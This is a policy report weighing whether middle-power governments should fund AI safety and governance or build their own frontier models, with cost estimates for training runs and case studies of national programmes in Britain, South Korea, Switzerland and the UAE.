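# Should governments fund AI safety and governance or build their own frontier models?

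## What choice do governments face?

The most capable artificial intelligence models come from a handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Governments elsewhere have limited money and few specialists for AI, and they have two broad options. They can try to build a model that rivals the leading ones, or they can leave model-building to others and pay for testing those models, making rules for them and protecting the public when people misuse them. The American withdrawal of leading models from foreign users in June 2026 made this choice more urgent, but Britain had already faced it in 2023.

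A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos was one in the spring of 2026. The label is relative, so an unchanged model loses it as others improve.

In this report, a middle power is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has enough wealth, market size or skill to matter in AI. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop and govern it. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada when she spoke in April 2026 of working with other middle powers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain fits the definition a little awkwardly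 because DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, grew out of University College London, though Google has owned it since 2014.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a government gives up when it commits money or people to one use. If a ministry hires ten machine-learning researchers to train a national model, it gives up whatever they would have found by testing foreign models.

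### Britain's decision in 2023

In December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government's outside advisers on AI argued for building British models. The AI Council's draft memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), called for "national and sovereign capability" in large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions and write prose. Without it, the council warned, Britain would hand a strategically important technology to overseas companies, and the gap would widen with time. The council expected open-source models to develop more slowly than the best private ones, and it thought hostile states could use language models for disinformation and hacking. The memo did not estimate what a British model would cost. In February 2023 Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT, told a parliamentary committee that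 the country was in an AI arms race and needed its own model, a "BritGPT".

The UK's March 2023 Budget set aside about £900 million for computing. On 24 April the government added £100 million to start a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large models, trained on very broad data, that people can use for many different tasks. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave the new body two jobs, ensuring "sovereign capabilities" and spreading the use of safe and reliable models. The money was for model infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. The government left open whether any of it would pay for BritGPT. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told Tech Monitor that the right course would be a mixture of things, "including looking at building foundation models", and that he would take the taskforce's advice.

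Over the summer the taskforce's emphasis moved towards safety. On 18 June ministers named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes his key task for the coming months as safety research, in time for an international summit that autumn, and says AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. In September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. That month Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his core objective was "state capacity", meaning people inside government who could judge the technology for themselves (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the department had one researcher with a machine-learning background when he arrived. Eleven weeks later he had ten experts, most of the spending so far had gone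 on recruiting, and private employers were offering such people ten times the pay. When Baroness Harding asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks and not to pursue opportunities, he said it was not, and described the matter as "a sequencing challenge", with the national security risks first.

The taskforce never got to its work on AI's opportunities. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute kept the safety research and testing. The rest of the mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as policy work. Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual sum for the rest of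 the decade, if the need continued. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told a later session of the Lords committee that this was about £65 million a year and £400 million in total (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

No minister announced in 2023 that BritGPT had been dropped. The plainest statement comes from a former member of the taskforce, who writes in Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a newsletter essay, that "we decided that BritGPT was not a good use of taxpayer money". This is one person's memory, and the writer now argues for more modest national models, but it is consistent with where the money and staff had gone by the end of 2023. In public the government was still undecided. Camrose told peers on 28 November that he saw the advantages of a sovereign model "in principle" but would wait for evidence. The following spring, after the Lords committee had urged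 ministers to explore the idea, Donelan (2024) rejected it as technology secretary. She wrote that the market was immature and changing very fast, cited the cost of infrastructure, and said that developing a sovereign language model was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" at that stage.

The taskforce might have reached that view partly because of cost. Ben Brooks of the London company Stability AI told the Lords that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train and develop. A British equivalent would have used up most of the taskforce's starting budget, and Hogarth expected about ten models of GPT-4's scale to exist by the middle of 2024.

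Britain instead created the first safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Such institutes usually have no power to regulate. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts seven more that followed within two years, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. The British institute (AISI) was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In April 2026, for instance, an AISI evaluation showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses.

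### Four things that people call building

Sovereign AI is AI that a state can run or control without another state's permission. The term can refer to models, computing power, data or rules, so two governments can both announce a sovereign AI programme and buy different things. A tax office that runs a downloaded American model on its own servers has sovereign computing power but not a sovereign model. The most demanding version is control of the whole supply chain, down to the chips. The Foundation for Science and Technology judged that infeasible for Britain in 2023, and Camrose told peers that a chip foundry alone would cost "multiple tens of billions of pounds" with very uncertain chances of success. Brookings (2026) judges it infeasible for almost any country, and Chatham House judges it infeasible even for the United States and China.

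A country that could never have afforded to train a model may still be able to afford to run it, if it can get a copy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Hogarth told the Lords that the computing resource behind a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, as when a doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes. Open-weight models appeal to countries that can afford only inference, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. After Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Stability AI produced its own customised version within days, and users downloaded that version about 300,000 times in a month.

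With those terms in hand, "building" can mean any of these:

- A frontier-scale model, which a state or its contractor trains to match the best in the world. BritGPT in its most ambitious form would have been one.
- A smaller national or local-language model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Singapore's SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia, Switzerland's Apertus, and Malaysia's ILMU, which outperforms global models on Malay-language tests. In Britain, University College London is leading work on a model that reasons in English and Welsh, as *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes; about 850,000 people in Wales speak Welsh.
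- An adapted open-weight model. HUMAIN, the Saudi AI company, used Llama 2 as the base for its Arabic models. The developer inherits most of the expensive training and pays only for the changes.
- Computing centres. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge are publicly funded supercomputers for AI research. They can train models, run other people's models or support safety tests, and buying them commits a government to none of these in particular.

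The dispute is about frontier-scale models. Hardly anyone objects that a Welsh-language model takes money from safety testing, and the institute that came out of the taskforce has priority access to the public supercomputers. Britain turned down a sovereign model but kept building in the looser senses. Donelan's 2024 response listed £1.5 billion committed to computing infrastructure during 2023 and said the government was working to improve openly available models for its own use. Camrose presented the computers as a way to keep open the option of a sovereign model later.

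The boundary is less clear in practice. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked Camrose about building a model from scratch and about a cheaper option, commissioning a developer to make something for official use with public-sector data. When Donelan refused "a sovereign LLM", she did not say which she meant. Advocates and critics of national models can likewise misunderstand each other when one side pictures a rival to OpenAI and the other a dependable tool for the civil service.

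### What the alternative includes

"Safety and governance" is just as loose, and the money can go to four rather different kinds of work.

AISI is best known for testing. Its 2023 founding paper set four early priorities: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. The tests inform decisions about release, but the institute does not certify models as safe and is not responsible for whether a company releases one. It also needs the company's cooperation, since in 2023 access to unreleased models depended on voluntary promises.

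Safety research has a longer horizon. It aims to find better ways to make models safe and to measure them. One problem singled out in the founding paper is that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do, so a reassuring result may only mean that the test was weak. Researchers can work on this problem without owning a frontier model, but they need to be able to study good models.

Legislators, regulators and courts make and enforce the rules. AISI is not a regulator. In 2024 Britain left AI to its existing regulators, gave them £10 million to prepare, and said it was too early for a new law aimed only at language models. The European Union passed its AI Act, which places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI. So a country can have a well-funded institute and few laws on AI, or the reverse.

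Defence against misuse means making the targets harder to attack. Hogarth's example was WannaCry, a ransomware attack that used no language model but did £90 million of damage and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. Better-protected hospital computers, or the deepfake-detection tools that the Home Office has been working on with industry, are useful whichever country's model an attacker uses. This part of the programme also needs the least permission from foreign developers.

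### The main positions

Those who would fund governance think a middle power gets more influence from expertise than from entering the race late. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that frontier systems will be governed through technical credibility like AISI's, not through competition. A policy brief from ai@cam and two other Cambridge groups recommends that Britain concentrate on applying generative AI and build on its strengths in safety and ethics, instead of competing to develop foundation models.

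A second camp wants governments to secure access to foreign models and concentrate on using them well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) adds that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most uses in factories, hospitals or shipping. Governments can bargain for access. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he expects guarantees of access to become part of the deals under which middle powers host large data centres. Brookings recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on at each layer of the technology, then spreads the risk across several suppliers and partners.

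The case for building alone starts from the fear that access to foreign frontier models will fail. The AI Council had this worry in 2022, and Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia have since announced national model programmes. Features and Targets defends a version that does not try to match the leading American developers. A state-backed laboratory would advance the best open models and keep one always available as a fallback, while the government kept seeking access to frontier models abroad.

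Others think only a coalition could afford to build a frontier model. In February 2026, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warned against concluding that a country that takes frontier AI seriously must build its own, but he now wants middle powers to build frontier models together. Reed puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, roughly four thousand times Britain's initial funding for its taskforce. The University of Oxford describes a similar proposal for a multinational project in which mid-sized economies would act together as a third voice alongside the United States and China.

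## What would it cost to build and keep up a frontier model?

Published figures for the cost of a frontier model range from tens of millions of dollars to $500 billion, mostly because people count different things. The small figures cover one final training run, the weeks or months in which a developer trains the model it means to release. The large ones cover an organisation that can make such a model and then a better one the next year.

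### From one run to a working developer

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two estimates for GPT-4. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, while the final training run used about $40 million of hardware and electricity. The hardware part of the $40 million is amortised, meaning it includes only the value the chips lost during the run. The paper assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because better ones come out. Amortising makes sense for a company that already has a cluster and will use it again. A government starting with nothing has to spend the $800 million or rent, and estimates based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice as high as the amortised ones.

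Neither price includes the work that comes before the final run. Developers try out designs on small models, abandon runs that go wrong, and test and adjust what they have made. Cottier and colleagues used the history of GPT-3 and two open models of similar size to estimate that this work brings total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Staff, including share awards, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models they studied most closely, while electricity made up only 2% to 6%. The $100 million that the House of Lords heard for GPT-4 covered development as well as training, so it is compatible with the $40 million.

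Those ratios come from models released by the end of 2023 and are probably too low now. Developers have since added long stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its results. They have also started using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in their own research. Running these agents takes chips too, so a developer now has a large inference bill even before it has any customers.

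Costs have also grown quickly. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. On that trend, the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI, the research group where most of them worked, now estimates that training costs are rising faster, at 3.5-fold a year (*Trends in AI*, 2026, updated in November). This fits the group's other estimates. The computing used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year, which implies that costs rise about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

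A leading company's total spending is far larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of that money pays for answering customers' requests, which a new state-backed developer would hardly need to do at first.

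### A $500 billion project and a $20 billion cluster

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) prices an entire middle-power project from scratch at about $500 billion over four years. The items it lists add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht wrote it in June, just after the American government had shut down Claude Fable 5, then the leading model.

| What the money buys | Leicht's estimate |
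|---|---|
| 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Rented computing and repurposed public supercomputers until those centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, new generating capacity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Roughly half of the members' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
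| Payments to keep voters, industry and host regions on side | $80 billion |

Leicht based his estimate of the computing needed on the build-out already scheduled for one major American developer. He assumed that the project would need less computing for inference than that company and perhaps more for research. The cost comes to $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip, including a premium for inexperience and for buying in a crowded market.

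He says that he is no expert on chips or data centres and that these figures "might be off by a lot", though he thinks they have the right order of magnitude. Some of the smaller entries are shaky. A group of 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, but he allows $10 billion. He sets aside about $3 billion of the $13 billion energy budget for running costs, which five gigawatts of steady demand would use up in about a year at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. But these sums are small compared with the cost of the chips, which account for more than half of the total.

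The $500 billion is also a gross figure, because the governments would own the company, as European states owned Airbus, and could later sell part of it. But the spending would continue after four years. Leicht expects a finished frontier model to help "for about three months" before rivals pass it. American developers fund their next models from enormous sales, while a newcomer without customers would need subsidies for the foreseeable future. Leicht offers the plan as a blueprint for believers or a reductio ad absurdum for sceptics, and he doubts that any cabinet will agree to it.

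The Oxford proposal for a multinational project, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), gives much lower figures. It projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

Much of the difference arises because the blueprint's figures are prices for one run and one cluster. A note at the end says that they leave out talent, and that a leading company may take on several such projects in a year. The blueprint does not include a budget for the organisation it proposes. It also uses the older growth rate of 2.4. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion.

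The estimates of how much computing power to buy still differ. Buying the leading cluster anew every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion at the blueprint's prices, while Leicht wants roughly seven times that for chips and data centres. Abecassis and colleagues hope to spend less, partly because members could pool the public machines they already plan. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories" would hold over 100,000 chips each, together about a sixth of the 3 million Leicht wants. Abecassis and colleagues also think the partnership could bet on new methods that need less scale, and they point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht thinks that bet is unlikely to succeed, since a developer with more chips and researchers would probably find the new methods first.

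Anthropic's accounts support Leicht on this point. His chips, rentals and energy come to about $80 billion a year, twice the annual rate of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which has been quadrupling each year. His figure may therefore be too high for a project's first year and too low for its fourth. The blueprint's figures are better read as the cost of training one model. The blueprint also says that a single middle power could not keep up a frontier programme "short of shifting into a war-time type of economy".

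### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that the leading developers may not be the ones with the largest training runs, so money alone may not decide who leads. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. That group includes models that advanced the frontier, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer goes further and says that algorithmic progress has dominated (Kaplan, 2026).

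A run of that size is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a developer uses Blackwell chips, which can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and keeps them busy at 40% of that speed. Then the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 31 million chip-hours.

Some 14,300 chips could finish the run in 90 days. Renting them at an assumed $4 per chip per hour would cost about $123 million. Someone who owned the chips could instead estimate the cost with Cottier and colleagues' method. At Leicht's price of about $96,000 per installed chip, the run would use up about $110 million of the chips' value, plus a few million dollars of electricity.

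The assumptions matter, though not enormously. If the chips run at only 30% of their top speed and rent for $5 an hour, the cost rises to about $200 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do twice as fast, would cut the original $123 million to about $60 million. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides an independent check. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the blueprint puts the cost of that run at $480 million, or $96 million for each 10²⁶ operations.

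So the final training run behind many of 2026's leading models cost about as much as the £100 million that Britain gave its taskforce in April 2023. Buying the 14,300 chips outright would cost $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion, which a rich country could also afford.

Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, and the exceptions may be its largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, made this point in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Mythos and Fable, the largest, may well have used more than 10²⁶, and he works with a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. According to Our World in Data, the highest public estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure.

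By the arithmetic above, even GPT-6 Astra's run would cost a little over $1 billion. That is about 25 times the $40 million for GPT-4 three and a half years earlier, or growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year. The largest known runs have followed the 2024 trend more closely than the newer estimate of 3.5-fold, though so many figures are missing that nobody outside the companies can be sure. On either trend, the cost of a final run would not by itself prevent Germany or Canada from building a frontier model.

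### Why a cheap run does not make catching up cheap

At its late-2026 rate, Anthropic's yearly spending on computing would pay for more than 300 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. If only a tenth of that went to research, it would still pay for more than 30. Developers learn how to make a run efficient through many experiments, most of which never become a product. A newcomer can save the cost of those experiments by copying only the final run, but only if someone shares the results with it.

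Nesov, for example, guesses that methods which became available in 2026 make pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, about three times as efficient. He estimates that a developer using them could now make a model as good as Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ operations, for something like $120 million. A developer without them would need about three times as much computation, and more still if it also lacked Anthropic's earlier methods.

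These methods also include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the ratio could be quite different at the frontier. Since they used only public material, any newcomer can have those gains for free, but companies keep their best data to themselves. Abecassis and colleagues say that the most expensive data is material that experts have written or labelled, and suggest that members of a partnership share the cost.

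Meanwhile, frontier models keep improving. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records how well the company's models predict unseen text from its own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

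The delay before a government can start makes this worse. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. In that time, the frontier would move by about 0.33 at the new pace, compared with less than 0.05 at the old one.

There are good reasons not to project the new pace very far. It rests on less than a year of models from one company. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that the measure ignores everything after pretraining. The chart shows OpenAI's models barely improving between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made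 them much better. The old pace therefore understates how fast the frontier was already advancing.

Other measures show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A doubling is a more cautious planning assumption than a factor of seven. Even at that pace, a project that took two years to match today's best model would end up about as far behind as one that took four years at the earlier speed.

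Falling costs do help countries that follow the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year. An earlier and more widely cited estimate was about threefold. If the higher range held, a training run that costs $120 million today could be matched a year from now for $2 million to $8 million. That would greatly help a country content with last year's abilities, but it would do much less for one that wants to stay level with the leaders, because they use the same savings to train something better. Leicht adds that a model some months behind would not protect against the danger that would justify the expense, which is Washington cutting off access to the best models.

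### Chips, power, people and secrets

A government that accepted the whole bill would still have to wait for several things, and might never get some of them.

Most of the chips are American products. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the blueprint. In October 2025 the blueprint counted the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the United States. A year later Epoch AI estimated that one site in Memphis, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.5 million. The blueprint acknowledges in a note that its plan depends on continued access to American hardware. Leicht expects Washington to consider blocking sales to any project that seemed likely to succeed. He proposes that members threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need, but this would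 use up most of their bargaining power in AI on one purchase.

Power and buildings are a more ordinary problem. Five or six gigawatts is several times what today's largest data centres draw, but a coalition could spread it across many sites. Leicht suggests hydro, wind and solar power in Scandinavia, Iberia and Australia, nuclear power in France and Finland, and former industrial areas in Germany. As evidence that fast construction is possible, he notes that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. Few governments have kept up that pace outside an emergency, and even experienced American companies take about two years to build a data centre.

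According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from countries other than the United States and China or work in them now. The list was drawn from Google Scholar in October 2025, using people who had the label "machine learning" on their profiles. The count is generous because it includes a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, an American who teaches in Toronto, and people from countries that would never join such a partnership. Citations also reward famous older papers more than recent experience of training very large models. The figure shows that middle powers have produced or attracted many excellent scientists, but it gives little idea of how many would move.

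Recruiting would require extraordinary pay. Leicht's $65 billion includes packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for each of about seven founders, and at least $10 billion to replace the company shares that recruits would give up. Even that might not be enough. Meta had ample money, chips and data, but Abecassis and colleagues think it has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. xAI has one of the world's largest clusters but has been renting computing power to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month according to Leicht. Meta and xAI are better evidence that money doesn't decide who reaches the frontier than the low cost of a training run is.

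Recruits matter so much because they know methods that their employers do not publish. Leicht calls hiring them a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. Companies' secrecy shows how valuable these methods are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR look at internal evidence, then redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

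Leicht thinks this route may soon close. Companies are compartmentalizing their research, and AI agents are taking over work that used to require people to share what they knew, so each researcher who leaves will take less knowledge with them. A new project would also have no frontier model of its own to write code and run experiments, so it would have to buy that help from the companies it hoped to rival. Leicht budgets $3 billion for this, but Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones.

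## What have national model programmes produced?

National programmes have produced many working models, but none that ranks among the best. Most have spent far less than their governments' announcements suggest, so their results mainly show what a country gets for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. South Korea offers the clearest evidence, because officials have stated how much their support is worth and its models have scores on an independent index.

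### South Korea's competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to test them every six months and eliminate teams until two remained in 2027. The target was 95% of the performance of leading global models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*, and LG aimed for more than 100%.

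윤 (2026) puts the whole programme at 530 billion won, or about $395 million, in *전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*. The parts with a published price add up to roughly 320 billion. An April 2025 government plan, 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), set aside 157.6 billion won to lease 2,000 chips. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) lists another 10 billion for shared datasets and 20 billion for broadcast video, with 2.8 billion available to each team for its own specialised data. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that officials valued the chips lent to three teams for the second half of 2026 at about 120 billion won. Most of the support is therefore the rental value of borrowed chips, and only Upstage applied for help with staff.

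Each of those three teams has about 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips. If a team ran them all continuously for six months at 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a seventh of the 10²⁶ used above as the yardstick for a leading model, and the team would have no computing power left for experiments.

The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and let in a startup, Motif Technologies, before holding its second round in August. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the four teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many difficult tests.

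| Team | Model | Index score | Share of Motif's score | Result of round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 100% | Out |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 79% | Through |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 74% | Through |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 66% | Through |

The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). That is an impressive result for a company with a small research staff. But none of the surviving teams reached 80% of Motif 3's score, so on this index they cannot have been close to 95% of the best model's score.

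The models had improved, though. SK Telecom's new model had 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and its average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026). The ministry said the gap with the world's best had narrowed since the first round.

The ministry dropped Motif, the team with the highest benchmark scores, because it judged Motif weaker on usability. It gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert opinion and 25 to users' ratings. Motif complained that the formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points. Some suspected that developers had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry had a reasonable case for rewarding usefulness over test scores, but its decision meant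 that the competition stopped supporting its best model.

There is less evidence that the models are being used. Upstage has connected its model to Daum, a Korean web portal, and SK Telecom has deployed its own model commercially. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged that the project's models still needed work before industry and academia could use them immediately. A month later he wrote that many workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models, and that the next goal should be AI that people choose to use at work (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*). In October an opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, told him that the project had produced too little to justify its publicity. Bae replied that the competition had brought many startups into the field and that the third round would aim for something close to the open models used worldwide (서 and 안, 2026,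 *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*).

### A second Korean attempt

The government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier programme from March 2027, nearly nine times the cost of the competition. Of this, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion is for training data, and companies must match the state's money, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, three times what Leicht allows for an installed Blackwell, so it may cover a good deal besides hardware. Even if they were only as fast as Blackwells, the 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 130 days.

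The larger budget comes with a lower target. The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, said it would be unrealistic to try to compete with American companies on equal terms. He thinks that about 5 trillion won of public money and the same amount from investors could produce models close to China's best. He also says that lending teams 1,000 chips each will not close the gap, and that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). The combined total of about $7 billion would still be less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

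Ryu's admission is probably the most useful result of the first programme. Korea has strong electronics companies, experienced engineers and a government willing to pay, yet after a year its officials concluded that they had spread too little computing power over too many teams. It is also unclear what will happen to the two eventual winners. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, and doubts the older project would then be worth continuing. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says the older project also set out to build a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports both views.

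### Apertus, Falcon and Sarvam

Switzerland aimed for a fully open model, one whose data and methods outsiders could inspect. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it on 2 September 2025. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, says that Apertus took more than 10 million chip-hours of public computing. At $2 an hour, the rate used in DeepSeek's published costs, that would be worth about $20 million.

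*Buy versus Build an LLM* attributes about 6 million of those hours to the 70-billion-parameter version, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of 10²⁶.

In the Swiss team's own tests, this version performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, an open-weight model released in July 2024, more than a year before Apertus. Apertus was further behind GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before. DeepSeek needed only 2.8 million chip-hours for the final run of V3, a much stronger model that came out in December 2024. Some of the difference in computing comes from V3's design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token, and from DeepSeek's use of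 8-bit arithmetic in training. But an inexperienced team also has to make dozens of choices about design and data that it cannot settle by calculation, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* calls the resulting penalty a "design tax".

The United Arab Emirates began earlier and briefly did better. In September 2023, Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute, led the main public ranking of open models, just ahead of Llama 2. It had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Falcon-H1, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The institute had become better at training small models, but its largest training run had not grown in two years, while the computing used to train frontier models was growing fivefold a year. The published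 figures for the later Falcon models cover chips and tokens but not cost.

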